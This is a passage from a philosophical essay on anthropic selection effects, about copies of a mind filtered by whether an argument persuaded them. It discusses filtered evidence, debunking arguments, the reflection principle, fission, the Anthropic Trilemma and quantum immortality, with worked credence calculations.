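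The table shows what happens if only the persuasiveness of the unsound arguments changes.

| Chance that an unsound argument persuades | Persuasion rate if C is true | Persuasion rate if C is false | Credence in C | Credence that one's own argument is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2% | 2.88% | 2% | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 20.7% | 20% | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 60% | 60.3% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.01 |

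In the last row, somebody has made the unsound arguments more persuasive, but they are still unsound. About 603 of the 1,000 copies survive if C is true and 600 if it is false, so being persuaded is almost no evidence for C. If the unsound arguments persuaded 95% of their hearers, more than the sound ones do, being persuaded would count very slightly against C.

The running case's rates of 2% and 0.5% fit this model if unsound arguments persuade 0.5% of those who hear them and about 1.7% of the arguments for a true claim are sound. A survivor would then have credence 0.80 that C is true and 0.60 that its own argument is sound.

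A survivor can learn more by checking the argument that persuaded it. Suppose it has a test that every sound argument passes but only one in ten unsound arguments passes, even among those that persuade. If its argument passes, its credence in C should rise from 0.59 to 0.85, the same credence it would have if unsound arguments had persuaded only 0.2% of their hearers. But if the survivor only rereads the argument and misses the same flaw again, it gains no new evidence.

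### A library in which every book persuades

The LessWrong post *On self-deception* describes an extreme case of the last row of the table. A superintelligent AI writes a library of books for one reader. Each book argues for a different religion, or for atheism, and is very likely to convert the reader, even though the reader knows the AI's purpose. The reader rolls dice to choose a book, gets the one arguing for Zoroastrianism, and becomes a Zoroastrian.

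A sceptical friend objects that the AI wrote the book to persuade, whether or not its conclusion was true. The convert replies that a textbook on Gödel's theorem also starts from its conclusion and presents only the arguments in favour, yet the theorem is true. So one-sidedness alone can't make a book worthless. But a textbook arguing against a proven theorem would have much more trouble persuading a careful reader, whereas every book in the AI's library is persuasive.

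One commenter gives what seems to be the right answer. If you expected to find the book extremely convincing whether or not Zoroastrianism was true, then finding it so shouldn't change your credence. The book can still be slight evidence if the AI finds truth easier to argue for. Suppose the book had a 99% chance of convincing you if Zoroastrianism is true and a 95% chance if it is false. Being convinced should then raise your credence from 5% to 5.2%.

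The convert also compares the choice of book to winning a lottery, which is unlikely beforehand but does happen to people. However, a lottery winner can check the ticket against the published numbers. The convert has no such check, because every book in this library convinces its reader, and the convert admits that reading the book on atheism would bring atheism back.

The mistake is easier to see with copies. Suppose 20 copies each read a different book, at most one of the 20 positions is true, and every copy becomes 95% confident of its own. Then at least 19 copies are wrong. In the running case, the arguments all support the same claim, so the survivors can all be right, but each copy still has to ask how often its argument would have persuaded it if C were false.

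The post's author replies that nobody can say what the book will justify without reading it, and that general suspicion should never completely cancel an argument that seems valid. Another commenter answers with an example about a coin that is either fair or lands heads twice as often as tails. You tell a servant to toss it a million times, search the record for a sequence that is 1.58 times as likely if the coin is biased, and report it. The servant reports "heads, heads, tails, heads". You have learned something, because you didn't know which sequence the servant would report, but the servant was almost certain to find one like it with either coin. Likewise, the details of an argument can be new to you without being evidence for its conclusion.

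An argument is evidence for a claim if it is better than you expected an argument for a false claim to be. If a superintelligence wrote a book arguing for Zoroastrianism and the book was weak, that would count against Zoroastrianism, because it would suggest that even a superintelligence could find nothing better.

One commenter raises the more worrying possibility that reading the book damages the reader's ability to apply any of this advice. Such a book is like a button that turns whoever presses it into a believer. The convert shows some signs of this. When asked why the dice picked the right book, the convert suggests that the Zoroastrian god may have interfered with them. That gives a reason to trust the book only to someone who already believes it.

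### Evidence from an advocate

Most advocates are less powerful than the AI, so their choice of evidence can still be informative. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with the two biases equally likely. Someone tosses it ten times and tells you, truthfully, that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. Yudkowsky says your credence in the bias towards heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose what to report.

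If the speaker picked those three tosses before seeing any results, the likelihood ratio is 2³ = 8, and your credence should be 89%. If the speaker always names three heads at random when there are at least three, you have learned little more than that at least three tosses landed heads, and your credence should be 59%. If the speaker names every head, the other seven tosses were tails, so your credence should fall to 6%.

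Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing unwelcome arguments just because somebody selected them. If you know a debate well, an opponent's choice of argument gives you no reason to suspect that you have missed evidence for your side, and you still have to address the facts the opponent mentions. Selected arguments are most dangerous to someone hearing about an issue for the first time and from one side only, which may well describe a copy in the experiment.

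In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) show that the strongest of many arguments need not be a worse guide than one chosen at random. They compare an evaluator who sees a random observation with one who sees the highest of several and knows how many there were. Their examples include an exam in which the candidate chooses which questions to answer, and a trial in which only the healthiest patients get a new treatment.

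To apply this to the copies, suppose each copy can score its argument for apparent strength. The score is partly noise, but every argument scores one point higher if C is true. The experimenter keeps one copy, which must guess from its argument's score whether C is true. The table shows how often it will be right, starting from even odds, for two kinds of noise. Normal noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Exponential noise only ever adds to the score, by 1 on average, and produces extremely high scores much more often.

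| How the experimenter chooses the copy to keep | Normal noise | Exponential noise |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 69% | 82% |
| The highest score of 1,000 | 93% | 68% |
| The first score above 3, however many tries it takes | 56% | 50% |

With normal noise, the best of 1,000 arguments is a much better guide than a random one. Very high scores are so rare that the top score almost always falls within a narrow range, which is one point higher if C is true. With exponential noise, the top score varies more. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that selecting the highest score makes no difference for exactly one shape of noise, the Gumbel distribution. Selection helps if the noise has a thinner upper tail than that, in a sense they make precise, and harms if the tail is thicker. As the number of arguments grows without limit, the top score becomes conclusive evidence about C with normal noise, but not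 with exponential noise.

A commenter on *On self-deception* makes the related point that it is better to hear the same evidence from a child than from an orator. Rhetorical skill adds noise, and if brilliant speeches for false claims are common enough, giving the best speech is only weak evidence of being right.

The last row of the table is less encouraging, because scores just above a high cut-off look much the same whether or not C is true. With exponential noise they look exactly the same. Di Tillio and colleagues find that this kind of selection, called truncation, makes normally distributed data less informative, whereas picking the maximum makes them more informative. It therefore matters whether the experimenter looked for the best argument or stopped at the first one that was good enough.

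A survivor that knows its argument was the best of 1,000 must also judge it against how well the best of 1,000 would be expected to score. With normal noise, a score of 3 for a randomly chosen argument should raise credence in C to 92%. But if 3 is the highest of the 1,000 scores, credence in C should fall almost to zero, because the chance that no argument scores above 3 is about 26% if C is false and only about one in ten billion if C is true.

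### Does the filter explain why this copy believes C?

Even if the survivor has allowed for all this, someone may object, "You only believe C because the experimenter deleted every copy that didn't." The objector would be confusing two things that need explaining.

In a 1984 book on natural selection, Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The admissions rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but not why Sam, one of the children, can. To explain that, we would have to look at how Sam learned. Sober thought natural selection was like the admissions rule in this respect. Helgeson's careful version of the claim, in *What selection can and cannot explain* (2013), is that selection can't explain why an individual has its traits rather than that same individual having different ones.

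The filter explains why all the survivors believe C, but copy 380 believes C because of the argument it heard. If the experimenter had deleted nobody, copy 380 would still believe C, alongside hundreds of unpersuaded copies. If the experimenter had instead rewritten every copy's memory to make it believe C, that intervention would be the reason for copy 380's belief.

Karen Neander objected that Sober treats natural selection as a mere sieve, although it is cumulative. Once selection has made one small improvement common, the next is more likely to arise in an organism that already has the first. Without the earlier rounds of selection, a complex organ such as an eye would probably never have developed, so selection seems to be part of why an individual animal has eyes.

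The dispute is now partly about identity. In *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, Birch (2012) points out that if Sober's argument worked, what selection can explain would depend on *origin essentialism*, roughly the view that an individual could not have had a different origin. Birch finds it surprising that biology should depend on whether an animal could have had different parents, and so different traits. He argues that the reasoning relies on a faulty test of explanatory relevance.

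Most of this doesn't arise if each copy hears only one argument. Copy 380 existed before the filter acted, so we can identify it without settling what its origin had to be. Neander's reply matters more if the experimenter works in rounds, as in Shulman's scheme for training emulations. Suppose the full case for C has five steps, and a copy has to accept each one before it can hear the next. If each step persuades 2% of the copies that hear it, a single copy has about a 3 in a billion chance of accepting all five. But if the experimenter makes new copies of the survivors after each round, some copy will very probably accept all five. The filter then partly explains why there is a copy that accepts the full case.

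Even so, the strength of the evidence depends on how the experimenter makes the new copies. Suppose the rates at each step are 2% if C is true and 0.5% if it is false, as in the running case. If the experimenter makes 50 copies of every survivor after each of the first four rounds, the ratios multiply, and under SIA a final survivor has odds of 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of C. If the experimenter instead brings the total back up to 1,000 each time, the odds are only about 4 to 1. There are fewer survivors to copy if C is false, so each gets more copies, which cancels the evidence from the earlier rounds. Final survivors in both cases remember accepting the same five steps, and selection partly explains their conviction in both, but those in the first case have far better evidence.

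### "You just believe that because..."

Telling someone what caused their belief can be a criticism or a defence of it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with his belief that his friend Tom's baby is a boy. He believes this because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. This memory is part of the cause of his belief and also a good reason for it.

The cause of a belief is troubling when it isn't a reason to hold the belief. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford philosophers of his generation mostly accepted the analytic/synthetic distinction, between statements that are true purely because of what they mean and statements whose truth also depends on how the world is. Those from Harvard mostly rejected it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, since having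 gone to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction was sound.

A survivor has a similar worry, because a random shuffle decided which argument it heard. But the shuffle isn't an irrelevant cause in the sense Schechter defines in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, which is a cause that bears neither on whether the belief is true nor on whether you have evidence for it. The shuffle affects what evidence a copy has. Copy 381 heard a different argument, so its failure to be persuaded doesn't show that it or the survivor responded badly to what they heard. Cohen's case is more like the version of the experiment in which every copy hears the same argument and only some accept it.

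White suspects that such worries are really about disagreement. Even if Harvard had no graduate students, Cohen might have reason to think that any it did have would reject the distinction. White grants that this would undermine Cohen's belief, but thinks the best explanations of why again involve the problem of intelligent people who disagree.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that disagreement is only one way to find out that we may have made a mistake. If a dictator has brainwashed everybody, nobody disagrees, but learning about the brainwashing should still shake our confidence. This seems right, and it applies to the survivors. They all agree about C, but they would agree whether their arguments were good or bad, because the experimenter removed everyone who would have disagreed. So their agreement gives them no reason to rule out a mistake.

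### Lucky to have heard the right argument?

A survivor might admit that chance determined its belief and conclude that it was lucky. In *Lucky to be rational*, Elga (2008) thinks that whether it can do so depends on how the chance event affected its reasoning.

In one version of Cohen's case, Oxford and Harvard teach the same standards of reasoning, but students at both are too easily impressed by their own professors. Elga compares these students to a pilot who works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii and then notices that the plane is very high. At that altitude, a lack of oxygen can impair her judgement while she still feels clear-headed. She should become much less confident in her calculation, even if it is flawless, because the altitude is evidence that she may have reasoned in a way that she herself would reject.

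In another version, the two universities teach different standards, and their students apply them perfectly. Elga argues that learning this needn't make a student less confident. The student may reason that at least one university must be teaching bad standards, and that she has no independent reason to think it is the other one. But we can't independently defend our most basic standards, so if the lack of such a defence were enough to undermine a belief, it would undermine nearly everything we believe. For Elga, the story only makes this general sceptical problem more vivid.

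Elga adds that it must be possible for people to learn that chance shaped how they think. In his example, parents toss a coin to decide which twin gets a treatment that makes arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive and which gets one with the opposite effect. Years later they show their daughter Jill, one of the twins, overwhelming evidence of what they did. After thinking it through, she will still have some opinion about God, and she should accept that the coin toss helped to produce it. If nobody could reasonably hold an opinion while accepting that chance helped to produce it, nobody could reasonably learn that chance had shaped their thinking, which Elga finds absurd.

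Most survivors are like the pilot. They began as copies of one mind, with the same standards, and a copy that accepts an unsound argument has usually missed something that is a flaw by those standards. In the model at the start of this section, the chance that a given survivor has accepted an unsound argument is 82%. A survivor that feels 99% sure of C should therefore correct for that risk, even if its argument is sound.

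In a different kind of example, from Vavova, you read some data about pet therapy as part of an experiment and come away convinced that it works. The researchers then tell you that they used hidden images to make half of the participants read the data that way, but they won't say which half you were in. You can't reasonably reply that pet therapy does work, that you believe it works, and that you were therefore in the other half. That reply would use the belief in doubt to show that the images hadn't influenced you.

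Vavova puts the chance that you were in the primed half at about 50%, but if you are convinced, you should usually think the chance is higher. Suppose the experimenter in the running case primes half of the copies, giving each a 50% chance of accepting its argument whether or not C is true. The other copies accept theirs at the usual rates, 2% if C is true and 0.5% if it is false. A copy that is persuaded should then be about 98% sure that it was primed, and its credence in C should be only 0.51.

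### What can a copy rely on when it checks itself?

Vavova's rule is that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. The reason must be independent of the belief itself and of the evidence and arguments for it. The rule doesn't lead to general scepticism, because it requires a positive reason to suspect an error. A friend's remark that you might be a brain in a vat isn't such a reason, but you should be seriously worried if the friend confesses to having tossed a coin last night to decide whether to put your brain in one.

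Elga agrees about the vat, but thinks it differs from the case of the universities. We can step back from our senses and correct them, as we do when we look through tinted glasses, but we can't step back from our final judgement about what all our reasons support. Vavova is less willing to excuse Cohen. Cohen thought that, setting aside the question in dispute, the two universities were equally good. If so, the strong link between where people studied and what they believed suggests that something distorted their judgement, and he had no independent reason to think it happened only at Harvard.

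A survivor that follows Vavova's rule sets aside how convincing its argument seems but keeps the fact that the argument convinced it. It can then treat its conviction like a reading from an instrument with a known error rate. In the model with sound and unsound arguments, this gives it a credence of 0.59 in C. Its credence doesn't return to 1/2 under the rule because the independent facts include the persuasion rates, which make being persuaded some evidence for C.

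The two views have different implications if an argument changes a copy's standards. Suppose one of the arguments leads the copy to give much more weight to simplicity, and C is the simplest theory available. By its new standards the copy has made no mistake, so Elga would allow it to remain confident. But the experimenter's figures show how often such arguments succeed when C is false, and the copy accepted those figures before it heard anything about simplicity. That looks like the kind of independent reason Vavova has in mind. Elga could answer that the copy has learned something about evidence and shouldn't have to reason as if it hadn't. This is fair if the new standards are better, but a copy with worse standards would give the same answer.

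Setting the argument aside can also seem too strict. A copy that has followed every line of a short proof may reasonably feel that it *sees* that C is true, and that statistics about other arguments no longer matter. Sometimes this is justified. Short proofs of false claims may persuade far less than 2% of the time, in which case the survivor should use that lower rate. But it can't conclude that obvious-seeming proofs are reliable for minds like its own just because this one seems obvious. It needs to know how often such proofs have turned out to be wrong.

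The survivor has a further problem if the argument may have damaged its reasoning in general. Elga assumes, for simplicity, that the lack of oxygen doesn't affect how well the pilot thinks about the news that she lacks oxygen. Vavova says only that we should revise insofar as we can, since we may not know how an influence has changed us. If accepting an unsound argument also makes a copy bad at arithmetic, its calculation of 0.59 is in doubt too. The copy would do better to use a calculation that the original mind wrote down before the copying, if it can still read that correctly.

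The survivor can still use some of the argument's content. Suppose the argument includes the claim that unsound arguments persuade only 0.2% of copies, not 2%. If the survivor believes this only because the argument convinced it, its reasoning is circular, like the Zoroastrian convert's reasoning about the dice. But if the argument includes the location of the experimenter's test records, and those records show a rate of 0.2%, the survivor can raise its credence in C from 0.59 to 0.85.

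## What should an agent expect before it is copied and filtered?

Before the copying, the original mind has a credence of 1/2 in C. It can also work out that every copy the experimenter keeps will reason correctly to a credence of 0.80. It seems odd for the mind to know this and stay at 1/2.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle that makes the worry precise. The *reflection principle* tells you to treat your future self as an expert. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, gives the exact rule:

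credence now in A, given that your later credence in A will be *r* = *r*

If you follow this rule, your present credence is the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you are to have each one. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) later defended a looser version, which requires only that your present opinion lie within the range of opinions you think you may come to hold. His example is a weather forecaster who announces at 6 p.m. that the chance of rain is 50%, although by the forecaster's own procedures any data that could arrive overnight will bring the figure below 20% by 8 a.m., so something must be wrong with those procedures. The original mind looks rather like this forecaster, since its credence is 0.50 tonight and the only figure anyone will report in the morning is 0.80.

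### The copies that balance the average

The forecaster's figure falls whatever happens overnight, but credence in C rises only in the persuaded copies. It falls to 0.496 in the unpersuaded copies, which are far more numerous. The table averages over the cases where C is true and where it is false.

| | Average number of copies | Credence in C | Number × credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded | 12.5 | 0.80 | 10 |
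| Unpersuaded | 987.5 | 0.496 | 490 |
| All copies | 1,000 | 0.50 on average | 500 |

Just before the deletion, the average credence equals the original's starting credence. The experimenter then deletes the second row, which raises the average to 0.80 but gives the persuaded copies no new evidence about C.

Yudkowsky calls this law *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Before you look at the evidence, your expected later credence must equal your present credence, so if one result would raise it, another must lower it. He illustrates a violation with the witch trials, which the priest Friedrich Spee saw as a confessor. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had held her there. Spee heard both arguments, while anyone who followed a single trial heard only one. Someone who meets only survivors also sees just one branch, but in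 the running case, unlike in the trials, the other branch did count against C.

The exact form of the reflection principle still holds. Supposing that copy 380 will have a credence of 0.80 in C, the original should also give C a credence of 0.80, because this amounts to supposing that argument 380 will work. But it doesn't follow that the original's current credence should equal the average of the later credences, because a deleted copy has no later credence to include.

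The same thing happens without any copying. Suppose a soldier crosses a field that is equally likely to be clear or mined, and a mined field kills nine in ten of those who cross it. If he survives, he should be 91% confident that the field was clear, and no other credence is possible afterwards. Beforehand, the right credence is still 50%. Both the averaging rule and van Fraassen's looser version therefore need an exception for people who may not survive to hold an opinion. The usual argument for reflection is that anyone who violates it will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. As Briggs sets it out, this argument assumes that the agent will still have a well-defined credence at the later time, so it already allows for this exception.

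In the better-known exceptions, the later self has lost judgement, lost evidence or adopted different standards. Briggs describes a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly, a diner who will soon forget having eaten spaghetti, and a university whose atmosphere would probably turn an agnostic student into a believer. Briggs therefore limits the principle to agents who are certain that they will update correctly on true evidence. The survivors in the running case do update correctly on true evidence, but the original still shouldn't adopt their credence in advance.

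If the experimenter keeps only one persuaded copy, chosen at random, that survivor's credence in C is 0.502, almost the same as the original's 0.500. The difference comes from the small chance that no copy survives if C is false.

### Dividing a belief among successors

Each copy is in much the same position before the filter as the soldier is before the field. The original is in a less familiar position, because it can be almost certain that several of its successors will survive. We need a rule for passing beliefs from one mind to many.

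*Belief update across fission* (Schwarz 2015) considers the case of Fred, who lives on a planet called Sunday, which has two moons, Monday and Tuesday. While Fred sleeps, a machine scans and destroys his body and sends a signal to Monday, where another machine rebuilds him. If a fair coin lands tails, the signal also goes to Tuesday, and a second Fred wakes up there. What should a Fred who has just woken up believe?

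Schwarz's rule has two steps. The first moves Fred's credence in each possibility to whatever follows it, and divides it if there are several successors:

shifted credence in a later possibility = sum of (credence in each earlier possibility × share of it that passes to the later one)

The second step is ordinary conditioning on the new evidence. If the coin lands heads, Fred has one successor, which gets the full 1/2. If it lands tails, he has two, and if the 1/2 is split equally between them, "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" each get 1/4. If Fred then learns that it is Monday, he should raise his credence in heads to 2/3. The 1/2 for tails is divided because, as Schwarz puts it, "you can't bequeath more than you own". The split needn't be equal, for example if one successor continues Fred less fully than the other.

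A Lewisian halfer gives the same numbers in the Sleeping Beauty problem. But Schwarz doesn't think the rule settles that problem, because Beauty's drug makes her lose information, while Fred loses none. In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) considers how to update when such a loss is unavoidable.

In the running case, the rule agrees with the survivor's calculation. The original gives 1/2 to C being true and 1/2 to its being false, and the rule divides each half into 1,000 shares of 0.0005. Persuaded copies get about 20 shares if C is true and about five if it is false, for totals of 0.01 and 0.0025. A persuaded copy's credence in C is therefore 0.01 ÷ 0.0125 = 0.80. The deletion doesn't change this result, because Schwarz's model excludes possibilities with no successor.

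The result is different if the experimenter predicts which arguments will work and never makes the other copies. The original's entire credence then passes to the persuaded copies, however many there are, and each should have a credence in C of about 0.502. The self-indication assumption (SIA) still gives 0.80. There will be no unpersuaded copies to balance the average, so an original that follows SIA knows that all its successors will have a credence of 0.80. This violates reflection, as does a thirder's move from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking.

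Schwarz's rule avoids this violation but conflicts with indifference among copies. Suppose Fred knows that two identical planets each have a Fred, and that only one of those Freds is about to split in two. He gives probability 1/2 to being on each planet. Afterwards there are three Freds with the same evidence, but the rule assigns 1/2 to being the one who didn't split and 1/4 to being each of the others. If each Fred instead assigned 1/3 to all three possibilities, his confidence that he came from the planet with the split would rise from 1/2 to 2/3, although he had learned nothing unexpected.

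Which answer is more accurate depends on how we combine the errors of Fred's successors. Schwarz's rule minimises their expected average inaccuracy. Minimising their expected total inaccuracy would give more weight to outcomes with more successors. Schwarz finds total inaccuracy an implausible measure, because a group of people who share a mistake doesn't get closer to the truth when one of them leaves. That seems right about the group's opinion, but it doesn't show that each successor's mistake should matter less when there are more successors.

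### Winning a lottery by copying the winner

If extra copies carry extra weight, an agent may be able to choose what it will experience. In Yudkowsky's puzzle *The Anthropic Trilemma*, a computer program holds a lottery ticket with a one in a billion chance of winning. The draw is a quantum event, so on the many-worlds interpretation every ticket wins in some branch. The program suspends itself before the draw. If it loses, it wakes up as a single program. If it wins, its computer makes a trillion copies, wakes them for ten seconds so that they see they have won, and then merges them back into one program.

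If every copy counts equally, winning has a weight of one billionth × one trillion, or 1,000, against about 1 for losing. The program should then be 99.9% sure that it will see a win when it wakes. It won't notice when the copies are merged, because it can't tell how many processors it is running on. It seems to have won the lottery by using a little computing power.

Yudkowsky lists five ways to respond. The simplest is to accept that the trick works. The program would then have something like a psychic power over its own future, and nobody else could detect that power.

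When Yudkowsky put the problem to him, Bostrom suggested that the program should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. This breaks an ordinary rule of probability. A program that has won at five seconds will almost certainly still have won at fifteen, so the chance of having won can't fall from 99.9% to one in a billion between those times.

A more radical response is that nobody can expect to be one later person rather than another. In five seconds, someone will have Yudkowsky's memories and someone else will be Britney Spears, but on this view no thread of experience connects him to either. He objects that a purely selfish person could then jump off a cliff without worrying, since somebody else would hit the ground.

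The LessWrong post *Duplication versus probability* defends a milder form of this view. A messenger with an urgent letter falls into a deep hole, where pulling a lever will create a duplicate of him at the top. He could instead tear out the lever's wiring and use it to climb, with a 50% chance of success. If delivering the letter is what matters, he should pull the lever, because duplication guarantees a messenger at the top and climbing gives only a 50% chance of one. The post concludes that "where will I end up?" has no answer, since the messenger already knows everything that will happen. He can still care about his successors. Likewise, the original in the running case can be unsure whether C is true and how many copies will survive, but there is no further question about which copy it will become.

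A fourth response is to deny that a trillion identical copies have any more experience than one. In a large enough universe, though, random fluctuations will occasionally assemble a brain with exactly your memories. You would normally dismiss the idea that you are such a *Boltzmann brain* because ordinary people are far more common, but you can't if the number of copies doesn't matter. This response may also fail to stop the trick, because each copy could look at a slightly different scene and forget the difference before the merger.

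Yudkowsky observes that real quantum branching doesn't permit the trick. When a quantum computer splits into a trillion branches, they divide the original's weight among them, and merging them adds the shares back together, so winning would keep its weight of one billionth throughout. But he doesn't see what would make the same rule apply to ordinary copies, which anyone can multiply by adding processors.

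Under Schwarz's rule, copying would not raise the credence in winning, since a trillion copies of the winner would inherit a total credence of one in a billion. The 2015 paper sets mergers aside, so the rule doesn't cover the whole trick. SIA gives Bostrom's pair of answers if the lottery is ordinary and nobody looks at the screen. A copy that wakes up should be 99.9% confident of a win, and the single program left after the merger should go back to one in a billion. For the original, the odds are one in a billion all along. It can foresee the swing in confidence, and it has no reason to buy a ticket that it wouldn't otherwise have bought.

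### Adam and Eve

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) seems to offer a different power, like that of the person who expects a boulder to swerve because they will create a vast number of observers if it doesn't. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) imagines that Adam and Eve are the first two people and know that if they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, which ordinarily has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening.

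Suppose there will be two billion people in all if Adam and Eve have a child. By the doomsday argument's reasoning, Adam's being one of the first two then favours the deer by a billion to one, so he should expect the deer with odds of about 100,000 to 1. The same reasoning implies that Eve can "choose" the top card of a deck Adam has already shuffled.

Bostrom's character Quantum Joe is in much the same position as the copy that wakes before a coin toss. He is alone in the universe, and a machine will make 10,000 clones of him unless a quantum device shows a zero, which has a 10% chance of happening. Under SSA he should be 99.9% confident of a zero, even though we should normally match our credences to known chances. Bostrom replies that this rule applies only to someone with no further relevant information, and that Joe has some because he knows he comes first.

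Bostrom, in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, argues that Adam's resolution is a sign that a deer will come but doesn't cause it to come, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain but doesn't cause it. Someone outside Adam's reference class would still put the chance of a deer coming at 1 in 10,000. We know that billions of people were born after Adam, so we can say that the plan would almost certainly have failed if he had tried it, though he would have been reasonable to expect it to work. Bostrom adds that we shouldn't judge a rule by how it serves two very unusual people if most people who use it do well.

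This shows that SSA doesn't imply that Adam has strange powers, but it doesn't make his confidence easier to accept. Bostrom calls the advice deeply counterintuitive and takes it as a reason to allow narrower reference classes. SIA removes the problem directly, just as it blocks the doomsday argument, so the chance of a deer stays at 1 in 10,000.

### Quantum suicide

*Quantum suicide* is a thought experiment about eliminating branches with bad outcomes, rather than multiplying those with good outcomes as in the lottery. Tegmark popularized it in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*. A gun is connected to a quantum measurement, so each pull of the trigger either fires a bullet or only clicks, with equal probability. When the gun is pointed at a sandbag, the experimenter hears a random mixture of bangs and clicks. Tegmark asks what she should expect to hear if she takes the sandbag's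 place.

If there is only one world, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten pulls. On the many-worlds interpretation, ten pulls produce 1,024 equally weighted branches, and she is alive in one of them. *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) points out that there is a branch with a living observer after any number of pulls. Tegmark concluded that she should expect to hear only clicks, and that she would become convinced of many worlds but be unable to convince anyone else.

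The original in the running case would make the same mistake if it reasoned that, because some copy will almost certainly survive, it will survive as that copy. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, traces the error to confusing an outcome's measure with its "effective probability". The measure is the amount of conscious experience in the branches where the outcome happens, and the effective probability is that measure divided by the total. The total usually stays constant, so we can ignore the difference between them. But each pull of the trigger halves the experimenter's total, so the effective probability of being alive among those who remain is 1. There is still no more surviving experience than before, and for practical purposes she has a 50% chance of dying each time.

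Mallah imagines that the bullets take several minutes to kill. During that time, half of the experimenter's successors are dying and half are unharmed, and the experiment was obviously a terrible idea. When the dying successors lose consciousness, nothing passes from them to the others. Making the deaths instantaneous leaves the survivors in exactly the same condition, so it can't make the experiment safe.

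Paul Tappenden has argued that what we should expect may differ from the branch weights when some branches contain no future for us. Mallah answers that this would require the surviving branches to gain experience whenever someone dies in another branch, and that no physical influence could cause that gain. David Papineau argues that if a branch is worth having because it contains your future experiences, a branch without them is worth less.

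Surviving ten pulls gives the experimenter no evidence for many worlds if she divides her credence by branch weight, because ten clicks then have a probability of 1/1,024 on both theories. She gets a likelihood ratio of 1,024 in favor of many worlds if she instead updates on "In some branch, someone with my past hears ten clicks", which is certain if there are many worlds and has a chance of 1 in 1,024 if there is one. But the same reasoning would work with the sandbag still in place, since any sequence of bangs and clicks she heard was certain to occur in some branch and had a 1 in 1,024 chance in a single world. Schwarz objects to this kind of updating because even one harmless measurement with two possible results would raise her credence in many worlds from 1/2 to 2/3 whichever result she saw. A bookmaker could exploit this predictable change to guarantee a profit.

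A defender could reply that the sandbag matters because without it only one sequence leaves anybody alive to hear it, but that means counting only survivors. Mallah's example includes other people. Suppose 200 out of ten billion people try one pull. About 100 survive if there is one world, and half of their measure survives if there are many. Survivors are the same small fraction of humanity on both theories, so being one of them isn't evidence for either. Mallah makes an exception for someone who is the only observer that ever exists and who survives many pulls, though even that person would have no reason to expect to survive the next one.

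Adlam (2015) goes further in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*, arguing that learning which branch we are in should never change our credence in a theory of the whole world. If many worlds is true, an observer who sees a result learns only which branch she is in, so no experimental result could support the many-worlds version of quantum mechanics over a rival that also allows the result. The survivor would then have no evidence, but many worlds would also lose the ordinary experimental support for quantum mechanics, a loss its advocates can hardly accept.

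### Quantum immortality

Some people extend the argument to every cause of death, since a person nearly always recovers in some tiny branch. *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses* (2023) quotes a biographer's report that Hugh Everett, who devised the many-worlds interpretation, believed it guaranteed him immortality. Most people who have discussed the idea recently reject it, including supporters of many worlds.

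Mallah's objections to quantum suicide apply here too, and he adds one about age. If we lived forever, nearly all of our experience would come after a normal lifespan, so we should be astonished to find ourselves younger than 100. Tegmark agreed that he "should expect to be the oldest guy on the planet" if the argument for immortality were sound. He thinks it fails because dying is usually gradual, whereas quantum suicide requires an abrupt transition. Mallah replies that a slow decline in one branch makes no difference to the branches where the person is well.

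The objection from age is less secure than the objection from measure because it relies on treating your present moment as a random sample from your whole life. The doomsday argument similarly relies on treating you as a random human, and SIA blocks both arguments in the same way. The objection from measure needs no such assumption.

### Guessing a digit of pi

Miller and Turchin combine quantum immortality with a fact that is the same in every branch, the tenth digit of pi. You don't know the digit, so you guess it before going to sleep. You will wake up only if your guess is right or seven quantum coins all land heads. The chance of seven heads is 1 in 128.

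If you wake up, you should be 93% confident that your guess was right, because 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/128) = 0.93. But if you are convinced of quantum immortality, you are already sure that you will wake up, so it seems you should be 93% confident now, which is absurd for a blind guess at a digit.

Miller and Turchin consider three responses. You could give up on assigning probabilities in such cases, accept that quantum immortality lets you predict digits of pi, or suppose that your future survival should change your expectations only about chance events like the coin flips. They also describe a counterargument based on the paths to survival instead of a comparison of the survivors. Your guess has a 90% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, you will still wake up in the branch where the coins all land heads. On this reasoning, your credence that you guessed correctly should be 10% both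 before you sleep and after you wake. More broadly, Miller and Turchin ask whether someone who expects to survive whatever happens can infer that AI is unlikely to destroy humanity.

The puzzle disappears if you drop the certainty that you will wake. Your chance of waking is about 10.7%, and if you do wake, your credence that your guess was right would be 93%. In the other 89.3% of cases your guess was wrong, so the correct credence is zero. The average across all cases is 0.107 × 0.93, or 10%, which is your starting credence. As in the running case, the survivor's confidence is justified, but you can't justifiably adopt it in advance.

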